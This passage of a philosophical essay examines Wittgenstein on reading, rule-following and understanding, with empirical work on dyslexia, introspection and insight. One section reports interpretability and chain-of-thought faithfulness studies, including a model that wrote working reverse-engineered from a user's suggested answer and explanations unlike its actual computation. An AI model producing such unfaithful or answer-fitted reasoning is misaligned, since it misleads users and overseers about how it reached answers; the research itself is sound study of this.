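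Plaut and his colleagues had more trouble reproducing how patients read. Damaging their network produced mild surface dyslexia, but not a case as severe as KT's. They came closer by assuming that a person's direct path from print to sound develops alongside one that goes from print to meaning to sound. Readers come to depend on the path through meaning for irregular words, and read those words less accurately when it fails. The "single-network" theory therefore has two paths as well. Its supporters disagree with Coltheart about whether converting print directly into sound needs both a word list and a set of rules.

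The network theorists' account predicts that people who lose the meanings of words will also become bad at reading irregular ones. In 2007 Anna Woollams and her colleagues tested this with 51 patients who had semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean. The prediction held up well across 100 sets of reading scores, with patients reading irregular words less accurately as their knowledge of meaning declined. But two years earlier Blazely, Coltheart and Casey had compared two patients with similar losses of meaning, and only one had trouble with irregular words. The network theorists can answer that people differ in how much they relied on meaning before they fell ill, which is plausible but hard to check afterwards. In 2010 Coltheart, Jeremy Tree and Steven Saunders showed that damaged versions of the dual-route model could also reproduce the scores of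 Woollams's patients.

Phonological dyslexia has led to a similar unresolved dispute. Network theorists attribute it to a general weakness with speech sounds, which impairs reading most when the word is unfamiliar. Most patients have such a weakness, but Tree and Janice Kay reported an apparent exception in 2006.

Neither side has won. In 2007, Conrad Perry, Johannes Ziegler and Marco Zorzi produced a hybrid model, with a store of whole words and a small learning network in place of the rules. It predicted how long people take to read particular words aloud considerably better than either of the models it combined. Brain imaging hasn't settled the dispute either. Jo Taylor, Kathleen Rastle and Matthew Davis combined 36 studies in 2013 and found that some regions respond more to real words and others to invented ones, which both sides can explain. Skilled readers probably have more than one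 way of getting from print to speech, but it is still unclear how those ways divide the work.

The networks also support Wittgenstein on the first-word question. Training changes a network's connections by tiny amounts, and each change affects many words, so an early correct answer might be due partly to luck and partly to earlier training on other words. One can inspect every connection at every stage and still find no moment at which the reading connection appeared. The objector in section 158 was therefore wrong to think that there must be one. This also undermines the contrast between pupils and machines, because the first-word question has no better answer for the network than for the pupil.

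If learners instead store words one at a time, there is a first stored word, but it is probably not the first word they *read*. Many three-year-olds recognise their own name on a coat peg, but few parents would say they can read.

### Would a mechanism settle what reading is?

Suppose Coltheart is right that there are two routes, and that KT read mostly by one and WB by the other. Each had lost a good deal, but nobody concluded that KT wasn't reading when sounding out a regular word, or that WB wasn't reading when recognising a familiar one. Neither route is then necessary for reading, so the common-mechanism view fails in its simplest form. Its defenders could say that "read" refers to either route, or to the two together. Putnam could accept this, because his definition of a disease explicitly allows for several causes. But this reply gives up the claim that one hidden process makes every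 case a case of reading.

If a single network handles all reading aloud, the typical cases would share a mechanism, and the common-mechanism view would be much stronger. But Wittgenstein also counts writing from dictation as reading. In 1892 the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who, after a stroke, could write from dictation but could not read back what he had written. No single mechanism is therefore likely to be the essence of reading in Wittgenstein's sense. A critic may fairly object that Wittgenstein created this variety himself. English speakers don't call taking dictation "reading", so its separate mechanism tells us little about the English word.

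A better test is to ask what we would say if the usual mechanism were missing. A woman might have read novels and letters aloud for forty years, including pages she had never seen before, and a scan might then show that her brain does it in a way no one else's does. Doctors withdrew the diagnosis of polio when they found no virus, but it is hard to believe that anyone would tell this woman she had never read a word. People would say that she reads in an unusual way, much as someone with an odd swimming stroke still swims.

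How the sounds come about still matters, though. We refuse to call it reading when the man recites his Russian sentence or the pupil says "table" by luck, because the page did not determine what he said. So the clear cases of reading aloud do seem to have something in common, since in each of them what the person says depends on the marks, through an ability he could use on other pages too. Wittgenstein's examples don't disprove this, and some of them rely on it. E V O B A persuades us only because it shows that the drugged man's sounds depend on the marks. But this dependence is a relation between a page, a reader and his speech that quite different mechanisms can produce, and it comes in degrees, as with a pupil who guesses half his words. Wittgenstein was right that no one inner process makes all these performances reading, but his survey gives much less support to the idea that they share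 nothing that explains why we call them reading.

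## Being guided by a sign or a rule

A driver comes to a sign that says "Turn left" and turns left. He may be obeying the sign, or he may live down that road and not have noticed the sign. He does what the sign says in both cases, but he does it because of the sign only in the first. The man who recited a memorised Russian sentence was like the driver who hadn't noticed the sign.

"Guided" covers much more than reading. People also follow arrows, orders, recipes, dance partners and rules of arithmetic. A defender of the single-process view has to identify what the obedient driver has that the other driver lacks, and then find it in all these cases.

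### A rule that nobody consults

In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein uses a series of small games to test the natural idea that a person who obeys a rule consults it, on paper or in his head. In game 33, player B has a table that pairs *a* with an arrow pointing right, *b* left, *c* up and *d* down. Given the order *aacaddd*, he looks up every letter and moves two steps right, one up, one right and three down. In one later version he only imagines the arrows, in another he moves without imagining anything, and in a third he sees the table just once, during his training.

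The training in game 39 doesn't use a table either. A tribe uses the same letters, and its teachers lead each pupil by the hand along the right path. A visitor draws up a table that fits everything they do, and Wittgenstein says we might call it a natural law describing the tribe's behaviour. In game 40 the people need no training, because the letters naturally give them an urge to move in the right direction. He points out that this mental mechanism, though it looks very odd, is the same one we assumed in the trained players once they had stopped using the table.

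We might say that people play according to the rule in all these cases, so playing according to a rule doesn't require consulting it. The tribe also shows that we should separate the rule from the sign. The letters in each order seem to guide the people in the tribe, because the letters determine where they go, but the visitor's table doesn't guide them, since none of them has seen it.

### The pianola and the key

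In game 42 the orders consist of dots and dashes, and B carries them out by dancing. A dash means a step and a dot means a hop, so "– ·" is the order to step and hop alternately. He can receive any combination of any length. Game 43 is the same except that only three orders occur, "– ·", "– · ·" and "· – –". We say without hesitation that the signs guide B in game 42. In game 43 we are inclined to say both that they guide him and that they don't, because he might just have learnt three dances with three names.

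Wittgenstein considers three ways to decide whether the signs guide B in game 43. Perhaps they do if he takes them one at a time, pointing to each dot or dash before he moves. Perhaps he must make a conscious connection, for example by looking up a picture of a man hopping. Or perhaps he must feel the strain of trying to remember what the sign means, and then relief when the right movement occurs to him. None of these is satisfactory, which Wittgenstein attributes to the game being so small. We want to say that the signs guide B if he *could* also have carried out other combinations of dots and dashes.

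This ability then looks like a state that B is in while he dances, although we can't find any such state by watching him. Wittgenstein replies with some simpler uses of "can". In one, people have boards with slots of different shapes, and they say of one board that a peg can be moved in a circle in it. The state here is the shape of the slot, which is visible. In another, a tribe tests sticks by bending them and says that a certain stick "can be bent easily". The stick need not look or feel special between tests, and when the tribe says it is in this state, they mean that it passes the test.

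We still feel that we could settle the matter by looking inside B, and Wittgenstein thinks this is because we have a machine like the pianola in mind. A pianola is a piano that plays itself from a paper roll, in which the position of each hole determines which hammer strikes and when. It is a clear case of one thing guiding another. The notches and teeth of a key also form a pattern, which makes the bolt of a lock slide, but we wouldn't say that the pattern guided the bolt. This is because the lock responds only to the one pattern it was built for, whereas the pianola can play any roll of its kind, including a new one. A musical box is like the lock, since it is built for a fixed set of tunes. Wittgenstein compares the notches of a key to the letters of a single word, and the patterns on a roll to whole sentences.

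He adds that no such mechanism is part of games 42 and 43 as he described them. The pianola shows one use of "guided" within a family of uses, and we may use it as a picture of the others. He is right that we call B guided without having looked inside him. But the comparison gives us a measure, the range of new signs to which a system responds correctly, that we could apply to B whatever was in his head. This measure also explains why game 43 is a borderline case.

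### Being led, and copying a doodle

Section 172 of the *Philosophical Investigations* describes five ways of being led. You are blindfolded in a field and someone leads you by the hand, so you have to be ready for a tug in either direction. Someone drags you by the hand somewhere you don't want to go. A partner leads you in a dance, and you make yourself as receptive as you can to the slightest pressure. You walk and talk with a friend, going wherever he goes. Or you walk along a track across a field and just follow it. The blindfolded person and the dancer are attentive to being led, but the person being dragged is resisting, and the two friends may be thinking only about their conversation.

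In the next section someone protests that being guided is surely a particular experience. Wittgenstein answers that the speaker is thinking of a particular *case* of being guided. If he remembers copying a text slowly, for instance, he will remember how carefully he looked from the print to his own page, and take that careful looking to be the essence of being guided.

Wittgenstein then suggests an experiment in which you draw any doodle and copy it next to the original, letting the doodle guide you. You notice nothing special while you copy it. Afterwards you are sure that the doodle guided you, but no description of what happened seems adequate. You looked at a curve, moved the pencil and looked again, and all of that could have happened without the doodle guiding you. So it seems that there was something else, too subtle to describe.

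Wittgenstein thinks we add this something afterwards. We want to say that we felt the connection, as we do with the letters that seem to cause our words when we read, but we don't remember any such experience. We look back at what happened with the concept of influence already in mind, and this affects everything we recall. The evidence is only introspection, and other people may report more than he did. If he is right, though, guidance isn't a feeling, which would explain why nobody can describe the feeling.

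None of this rules out a connection between the doodle and your hand. Your hand went left where the doodle went left and would have gone right if the doodle had, and you knew this without having to feel it.

### The pupil who writes 102 after 100

Rules raise a further difficulty, because a rule is supposed to guide people in cases nobody has thought of yet. In the second part of the *Brown Book*, a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series when given orders such as "Add 1" and "Add 3", using only examples between 1 and 85. She then orders him to add 1. He does so correctly up to 100, then writes 102 and 104, and after 300 he starts adding 3. When the teacher objects, he points to the later numbers and says he did the same thing there and thought it was what she wanted.

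Showing the pupil the old examples again does not help, since they fit what he did. He seems to naturally understand "Add 1" as we would understand "Add 1 up to 100, then 2, and so on". Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally looks from the fingertip towards the shoulder when we point.

Wittgenstein argues that if the words of a rule cannot determine a step in advance, a mental act that accompanies the words can't either. He is answering the reply that the correct step is the one the teacher *meant*, and that she meant the pupil to write 101. She also meant 199 to follow 198 and 1,041 to follow 1,040, and she can't have performed a separate act of meaning for each of infinitely many steps. Perhaps she performed one act from which all the steps follow, but she and the pupil disagree about what follows from a general rule. If an image or a formula went through her mind when she gave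 the order, he could continue from that in his odd way too.

She may insist that she knew at the time that 101 comes after 100. In one sense she did, because she would have said "101" if anyone had asked. Wittgenstein calls this a hypothesis, though usually a very safe one. It doesn't describe anything that happened when she gave the order. Similarly, the man who asked for a children's game could truthfully say that he hadn't meant gambling, even though dice had never crossed his mind.

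It doesn't help to suppose that she needs a new intuition at every step. Wittgenstein thinks it would be less confusing to speak of a decision, but usually she doesn't decide anything either, and just writes the next number. He thinks the puzzle comes partly from confusing causes with reasons. Something may cause her to write 101, but her reasons soon run out. Hauptli quotes Wittgenstein's remark in section 217 of the *Investigations* that when he has exhausted his justifications, he is inclined to say "this is simply what I do". In section 198, Wittgenstein adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts.

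Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned this passage into a sceptical argument. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so you ought to answer 5. Your past answers fit both operations. Your disposition to say 125 doesn't settle the question either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition to give an answer doesn't make it the one you ought to give. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about you makes it true that you meant addition. We may still say that you did, provided your answers agree with other people's closely enough for them to trust you with sums.

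John McDowell's main reply to Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), is that he overlooks the rest of section 201. The section states a paradox, that any action can be made to agree with a rule on some interpretation, but then calls this a misunderstanding. There must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and we show it by what we do in actual cases. The blog Christian Humanist explains that interpreting a rule means replacing one expression of it with another, which people sometimes have to do but usually don't. McDowell's reply is good as a reading of Wittgenstein but less satisfying as an answer to the sceptic, who wanted to know what grasping a rule consists in and learns only that we ordinarily manage to do it.

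### Guidance as causal control

The test that separated reading from reciting can be extended to signs in general, and it doesn't rely on feelings or acts of meaning. On this causal account, a sign guides a response if it causes the response and a different sign would have caused a different one. The obedient driver meets this condition, because he would have turned right at a right-turn sign, but the driver who was going home does not.

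The pianola easily passes this test, since a different roll would make it play a different tune. But the lock passes too, since the key makes the bolt slide and a different key would not have moved it. To exclude the lock, we have to require that many different signs would each produce their own response in a systematic way. Game 43, which has three signs, is then a borderline case, and Wittgenstein also left it as one.

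A dragged hand also counts as guided on the causal account, since it goes wherever the other person pulls it. That agrees with section 172, but a sledge would count for the same reason, and a sledge doesn't follow instructions. The dancer counts as well, but the force that directs the dragged hand also moves it, whereas her partner's light pressure couldn't move her across the floor, and she takes the step with her own muscles. The pianola is like the dancer in this respect, because air pressure from the pedals or a motor works the hammers and the holes only determine which of them strike. The causal account can therefore distinguish being guided by a signal from being pushed or pulled, if its defenders add that the sign must direct the movement without supplying the power for it. The dancer can also refuse, which the pianola can't, but the obedient driver would be no less guided if he were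 too timid to refuse.

The condition about different signs needs some care. A track may guide a man to the village even though he would have walked the same line towards the church tower without it. A sign can also affect what someone does without guiding him. A notice demanding silence may silence a visitor only because its enormous red letters startle him, and he would have fallen silent just the same if they had invited him to sing. To find out whether he is obeying the notice, we have to change what it says while keeping the size and colour of the letters the same.

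The causal account does not address the problem of the pupil. The order "Add 1" caused him to write 102, and he would have written something else if the teacher had said "Add 3". The sign controls what he writes, but he still writes the wrong number. Similarly, a pianola with crossed tubes might play an F for every G. The roll would control it perfectly, but we would call it broken because of what people make pianolas for and how they use the rolls. We could not learn this by examining the tubes alone.

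So causal control is a fairly good answer to the question about the two drivers, and it seems to be present in all five of Wittgenstein's examples of being led. But it doesn't determine what would count as following the sign *correctly*. We need something like the custom in section 198, or at least a designer's purpose, to determine that.

### When people explain their own choices

If guidance were a feeling, people would be the best authorities on what guides them, but if it is causal control, they could easily be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collects evidence that people are often wrong about what guides them.

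In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned the position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Learning pairs such as "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide, and across the study such word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from about 10 to 20 per cent. The students typically explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

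Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that we often explain what we do by applying a shared theory of what makes people do such things, rather than by observing the cause. Such explanations are correct when the theory happens to be right.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the comparison was unfair, because such an effect shows up only when someone compares many people, and each shopper knew about only one choice. This excuses the shoppers for missing the influence of position, but it doesn't make their explanations true. The studies also concern influences that no sensible person would offer as a reason, so they are much weaker evidence about a cook following a recipe. She can say that she added two eggs because the recipe listed two,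 and she would usually be right.

### When a language model explains its answer

The same question arises for large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue a text one word or part of a word at a time. They can give explanations for their answers as readily as the shoppers could. But researchers can change what happens inside a model and run it again, which nobody could do with the shoppers.

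Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic. Most units in such a network do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using units that are easier to interpret. One such unit becomes active when a number ending in 6 is to be added to a number ending in 9. The researchers traced how these units affected one another, and tested the result by suppressing or swapping the corresponding activity in the original model.

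For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths working at the same time in the model. One estimated the total at about 92. The other handled only the last digits and had in effect memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it differs from the one the researchers found, although both treat the last digit alike. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately. Nisbett and Wilson said something similar about people.

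This explanation came after the answer, so we wouldn't expect it to have guided the addition. Cases where the reasoning comes first and appears to lead to the answer are more worrying. In another of the Anthropic experiments, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out by hand that the result was 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, which it had got by working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. The real value, in radians, is about 0.76, so 0.8 looks plausible. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the written working changed to reach the new number. On an easier problem, which only required the square root of 64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested.

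The researchers chose these examples because the method worked on them, and they say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples show that a written calculation is not always what produced the answer, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Other researchers have tried to measure how often a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer. A common design gives the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint says that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, chosen at random from those the model had not given. Only the cases where the model switches to the professor's answer count, since in those the hint presumably made the difference. Researchers have often called the written reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't mention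 the hint, but the paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. That seems right in principle. A student who hears what the professor thinks may find good arguments for it and be convinced by them, even if she never mentions him. But her account would still leave out why she looked for those arguments.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young tested 12 models in 2026 and found that faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and that training method predicted it better than model size did. The same paper cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers in training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without making the answers worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that work tested only hints that appealed to the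 models' tendency to agree with the user.

A more direct test changes the reasoning itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small models 250 puzzles made of invented words, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. A puzzle might state that the teacher of Dask is Grunkum and the brother of Grunkum is Velp, then ask for the brother of Dask's teacher. The model had to write each step before its answer. Each puzzle took two to six steps, and for every step the researchers prepared a false alternative that would lead to a known different answer.

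They then intervened in two ways. In one, they replaced the name in the written step and let the model continue. In the other, they left the text alone and replaced the network's internal activity at the place where the model had written the name with activity from a run with the alternative name. They counted a step as driving the answer only if the answer changed to the exact one they had predicted.

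| | Larger model (4 billion parameters) | Smaller model (1.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed as predicted after editing the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Answer changed as predicted after changing internal activity | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| The same internal test, puzzles of two steps | within 75–79% | 68.4% |
| The same internal test, puzzles of six steps | within 75–79% | 29.7% |

Putting the copied activity at a random place in the larger model's text gave the predicted answer only 11.3 per cent of the time. Changing the original fact in the prompt gave it 83 per cent of the time, so 76.9 per cent is close to the most this method could be expected to achieve. About three quarters of the larger model's written steps therefore guided its answer. The smaller model's steps guided it much less often on long puzzles, even those it solved. The researchers used only puzzles with correct and properly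 formatted answers, which left 224 for the larger model and 120 for the smaller. They warn that looking up invented names is very different from ordinary mathematics or programming, where the rates could be quite different.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how far the reasoning drives the answer, because the model may simply reread the altered step and follow it. But we counted following an altered text as evidence of guidance in the reader, the dancer and the person copying a doodle. The 88.2 per cent is therefore good evidence that the written steps can direct what comes next. They may still not have done so in the original run, just as the man on the track might have used the church tower instead. The internal test comes closer to showing whether they did, but it could underestimate their influence, because it changes the activity only from one stage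 of processing onwards and later words can still draw on the unaltered earlier stages.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal concepts active when a model reasons in writing with those active when it answers directly. They then removed the shared concepts and measured how much less probable the answer became. The drop varied greatly between layers of the network, and a close match between the two sets of concepts did not reliably indicate that the shared ones were driving the answer. Similarly, a driver who says "left" to himself as he passes a sign may be turning left because that is his way home, not because of the sign.

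## Understanding how a series goes on

Wittgenstein also describes a case in which the learner, unlike the pupil who wrote 102 after 100, is not told the rule. A writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches and tries to find the system, until B calls out, "Now I can go on!" B seems to understand at a definite moment, so if "understanding" names a single process, this should be a good place to find it.

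### What may happen to B

In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein lists several things that may happen to B. He may have been trying out formulas, and when A wrote 19 he thought of n² + n − 1, where n is a number's place in the row. The 29 that followed fitted it. Or he may have watched with some tension and hazy ideas, without thinking of a formula, and told himself that A was squaring and adding one more each time. This works too, since the row is 1 + 0, 4 + 1, 9 + 2, 16 + 3, 25 + 4. With an easier row, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, he might simply write 10, perhaps with the quick intake of breath that goes with "That's easy!"

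The *Philosophical Investigations* has two more versions. In one, B asks himself what the differences between the numbers are. They are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the next difference should be 12 and the next number 41. In the other, nothing occurs to him except the words "Now I know how to go on", perhaps with a feeling of relief, and he then continues the series correctly.

In each case we would normally say that B knew how to go on. The man who noticed the differences never thought of the formula, and the man who just wrote 10 may have thought of nothing, so none of these events is necessary for knowing how to go on.

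None of them is sufficient either. Wittgenstein remarks that we would not say a parrot could continue the series if it uttered the formula. Nor would we say so of a boy who has never learnt algebra and repeats the formula from his sister's homework. Someone might notice the differences 4, 6, 8 and 10, expect them to start again at 4, and write 33. People who are wrong feel relief just as easily. Even writing 41 proves little if B chose it because it is his house number.

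In section 145 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says of a pupil learning to write the ordinary numbers that no one can state how many he must write correctly to count as understanding the series. The same difficulty arises in identifying the first word a learner reads. There is also no sharp line between systematic and random mistakes, though if the pupil copies 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are almost tempted to say that he has understood the series wrongly rather than not at all.

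B's success also depends on which formula A has in mind. The formula n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) gives the same first five numbers, because the product at the end is zero for each of them. For the sixth number the product is 120, so the result is 161 instead of 41. If A had this formula in mind, B could go on with *a* series but not with A's, and nothing in B's mind or brain would have to be different.

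### What the circumstances add

Wittgenstein allows that, since uttering the formula isn't enough, there must be something else behind it, but he suggests that this may be the circumstances. B has learnt algebra and has used such formulas before, and people who think of the right formula generally continue correctly. In the *Brown Book* he compares the search for a further process to a misunderstanding about the word "chair". A man hears that the word doesn't mean the particular chair in front of him, so he looks round the room, or even inside the chair, for what it does mean.

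The circumstances justify B in saying that he can go on, but he isn't describing them. Similarly, a man who raises his hand at an auction makes a bid only because of the setting, but he isn't describing the setting. Wittgenstein suggests calling B's words a "signal", and says we judge whether B used it rightly by what he goes on to do.

One could object that the algebra lessons matter only because of what they left in B's head. If a man who had never had a lesson woke up with all of B's skills, we would soon agree that he could continue such series. That seems right, so B's schooling is mainly evidence of something he has now. But people who say "he can go on" may still mean different things by it.

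Wittgenstein illustrates this point with a question to a doctor, "Can the patient walk?" If the patient broke his leg, "His leg has healed" may be a complete answer. If he also injured his spine, the doctor might say that he can walk as far as his leg is concerned. "Can he speak?" may be about a sore throat or, for a small child, about whether he has learnt to talk. So in the right setting we can replace "he can walk" with "his leg has healed", although the two sentences don't generally mean the same thing. Wittgenstein warns against supposing that each case has a complete set of conditions, such that a patient who met them all could not help walking.

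"B can continue the series" works in the same way. We may say it to contrast a man who knows the formula with one who doesn't, or, when both know it, to contrast a man who can write numerals with one who has forgotten how. We may also be contrasting a man in his normal state with one suffering from shell shock, or someone practised in such exercises with a beginner. A defender of the single-process view can reply that the ability is the same in every case and only the obstacles differ. That is plausible for shell shock, which may leave a man's knowledge of the formula intact, but much less so for the beginner, who hasn't acquired the ability yet.

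### "I could do it then"

Suppose B says he can continue, and then gets stuck when A asks him to. He might admit he was wrong, or insist he could do it then and can't now. Wittgenstein says each reply is sometimes correct. He gives five examples but doesn't discuss them individually.

- B saw the formula in his mind when he spoke and has since forgotten it. He can fairly say that he could do it then, because he would probably have continued if A had asked at once.
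- He had said the next five numbers to himself, 41, 55, 71, 89 and 109, and they no longer come to him. This depends on where the numbers came from. If he was recalling a list, he might have been stuck at the sixth.
- He had calculated those five numbers and still remembers them, but has forgotten how he did it. He could continue the series then, and now he can only recite a piece of it.
- He says, "Then I felt I could continue, now I can't." This gives us very little reason to think that he could.
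- He had said that he could lift a weight, when his arm didn't hurt, and now it does. His earlier claim stands, because the pain is new.

In all five examples, it matters what B would have done if asked straight away, and why he fails now. An event that occurred as he spoke, such as seeing the formula, matters because it makes it more likely that he would have succeeded. However, people also say "I thought I could lift this weight, but I see I can't" when nothing has changed except that they have tried.

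### What Wittgenstein denies

In section 154 Wittgenstein draws his best-known conclusion from the series: "Try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all." His examples of mental processes are a pain growing and lessening, and hearing a tune. These last for a time, and one can ask when they stopped. Someone can be in continuous pain since yesterday. He can also have understood a word since yesterday, but it would be odd to say that he has understood it *continuously*, and it is unclear what it would mean to ask when he stopped. Wittgenstein also asks whether a man knows how to play chess all the time or only while he is making a move. The second answer would imply that knowing how to play chess takes much less time than a game does.

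This is a good argument against identifying understanding with an episode in consciousness. It is weaker against identifying it with a lasting state, since a person can be in such a state, like having a blood group, without anything happening. Section 149 considers whether understanding is a lasting state of a mental mechanism, which the Blue Book contrasts with a toothache. Wittgenstein objects that we ought to have two ways of finding out about such a state, from what the person does and from how the mechanism is built. Nobody had the second when he was writing. The work on reading has since supplied a little of it, but nobody can yet tell from B's brain that he has found the rule.

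Wittgenstein gives another argument in section 153. If we found something that happened in every case of understanding, why should that *be* the understanding? If the process is hidden, how do we know what to look for? And how can B have said "Now I understand" because of it? Researchers can answer the last two questions. They look for whatever explains B's success, as Chihara and Fodor recommended, and B doesn't have to observe the cause of his own exclamation. The first question is harder, because a process might occur every time and be only a by-product, like the intake of breath.

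Wittgenstein denies only that "Now I understand" is a report of a further process behind or alongside the formula. He does not deny that B understands, or that something in B's brain makes this possible. He says that some mental processes are characteristic of understanding, and that B may have had a special experience when he grasped the principle.

### Understanding as an experience

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson argues that there is an experience of understanding. He imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences of listening are surely very different. Strawson calls what Jacques has and Jack lacks "understanding-experience", and he thinks philosophers have neglected it, partly because it lacks the kind of distinctive quality that a smell or a colour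 has.

The example is convincing, and it helps correct anyone who concludes from Wittgenstein's examples that understanding has no experience of its own, only odd accompaniments like tension and relief. But it doesn't show that understanding consists in that experience. A German who sees the English word "gift" may take it to mean poison, as *Gift* does in German, and he will have the experience as fully as anyone even though he has misunderstood the word. Jacques also still understands French when he is asleep and not having the experience.

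In sections 138 to 141, Wittgenstein also questions what an experience could contribute to understanding. Suppose that a picture of a cube comes to mind when you hear the word "cube". If you then point to a triangular prism and call it a cube, your use of the word seems not to fit the picture, but you can easily imagine a method of projection on which it does. Adding the method to the picture, for instance with lines between two cubes, helps no more than a second table did in the copying example. This matters, as Zalabardo (2003) explains, because if B grasps something in an instant, some of his later behaviour must accord with it and some must conflict with it. It is hard to see how a picture or a feeling could by itself determine which behaviour accords and which conflicts.

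Someone trying to remember a tune is in a similar position to B. The person suddenly says "Now I know it!", although he can't have heard the whole tune in that moment. Perhaps he feels as if it were all there. If he then begins to sing and gets stuck, he may have been certain and still wrong.

### How reliable the feeling is

Psychologists have measured how often such certainty is justified. In four experiments, Carola Salvi, Emanuela Bricolo, John Kounios and colleagues gave people puzzles with short time limits (*Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions*, 2016). In one kind of puzzle, people had to find a word that goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). In another, they had to recognise an object in a degraded picture. After each answer, they said whether it had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out step by step. With the word puzzles,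 94 per cent of the sudden answers were correct, compared with 78 per cent of those worked out step by step. With the pictures, the figures were 78 and 42 per cent.

So the feeling of sudden insight is a fairly good sign of being right, though more than a fifth of the sudden answers to the pictures were wrong. Salvi and her colleagues think that sudden answers reach consciousness only when an unconscious process has finished, while people working step by step can guess when time runs out. This fits their finding that when people failed to solve a problem, those who worked step by step tended to give a wrong answer and those who relied on insight tended to give none. However, people decided for themselves which answers to call insights, and they may have used the word more readily when they felt confident.

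In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen, Benjamin Kaveladze, Jason Tangen and colleagues tried to separate the "aha" feeling from the idea it belongs to. They showed 300 people true and false statements, some with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium" for "lithium" in a statement that lithium is the lightest metal. People rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had just solved its anagram, even when the statement was false. The effect was largest, at about 0.63 of a standard deviation, when solving the anagram gave them an "aha" feeling. Solving an anagram is no evidence that the statement containing it is true, but people had transferred the feeling from one to the other.

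Two years later, Hilary Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues induced false insights by first showing people words related to a wrong solution that looked very like the anagram. These false insights were fairly common, though people felt them less strongly than correct ones.

In all these experiments, the researchers judged whether answers were correct independently of how the answers felt to the participants. They treated the feeling as a symptom, in the sense explained earlier, and measured how well it correlated with success. If the feeling had been the understanding itself, they would have had no separate fact to compare it with.

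### Understanding as an ability

In section 150 Wittgenstein says that the grammar of "know" is closely related to that of "can" and "understand", and adds the phrase "mastery of a technique". Many of his followers have concluded that understanding is an ability. This view explains why Jacques still understands French in his sleep, why the parrot doesn't understand the formula, and why we test B by asking him to continue. Hans-Johann Glock has defended Wittgenstein's related claim that having a concept is an ability, according to Ahmed's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the *Investigations*.

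But "ability" may be no more unified than "understanding". Wittgenstein found a "vast net of family likenesses" among the uses of "can". When we say that someone can do something, we may be guessing what he will do, describing the state he is in, or reporting that he has passed a test. Wittgenstein also imagines a language in which people may say "I can" only while they are doing the thing. It would be very inconvenient, but he sees no deep difference between it and ours, in which we accept other grounds as well.

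A critic can also point out that a pocket calculator can produce the series as far as anyone likes without understanding it. Defenders of the ability view reply that someone who understands the series can do much more than produce it. He can say what number is in the twentieth place, notice a misprint in A's row, or explain the rule to a friend. This is a good reply, but it appeals to several abilities, and a person may have some of them and lack others.

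### Understanding as a definite state

McDowell, a critic of Kripke, thinks that readers of these passages have gone too far. His essay *Are Meaning, Understanding, etc. Definite States?* (2010) begins with Warren Goldfarb's claim that Wittgenstein evidently wants to persuade us that understanding, believing and the like are, in some sense, not particular or definite states. Goldfarb immediately grants that someone who understands a word is in a particular state, that of understanding it. McDowell objects that Goldfarb then drops the subject without explaining what kind of talk about states remains acceptable.

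As Ahmed summarises the essay, McDowell admits that the passages around section 154 can give the impression that understanding is not a definite state. He thinks later passages, in which Wittgenstein discusses remembering the moment one came to understand something, correct this impression. On this reading, Wittgenstein's real target is the idea that B's mind somehow flies ahead and completes every step of the series before he writes anything. We can drop this idea and still say that B was in a state of understanding from the moment he called out.

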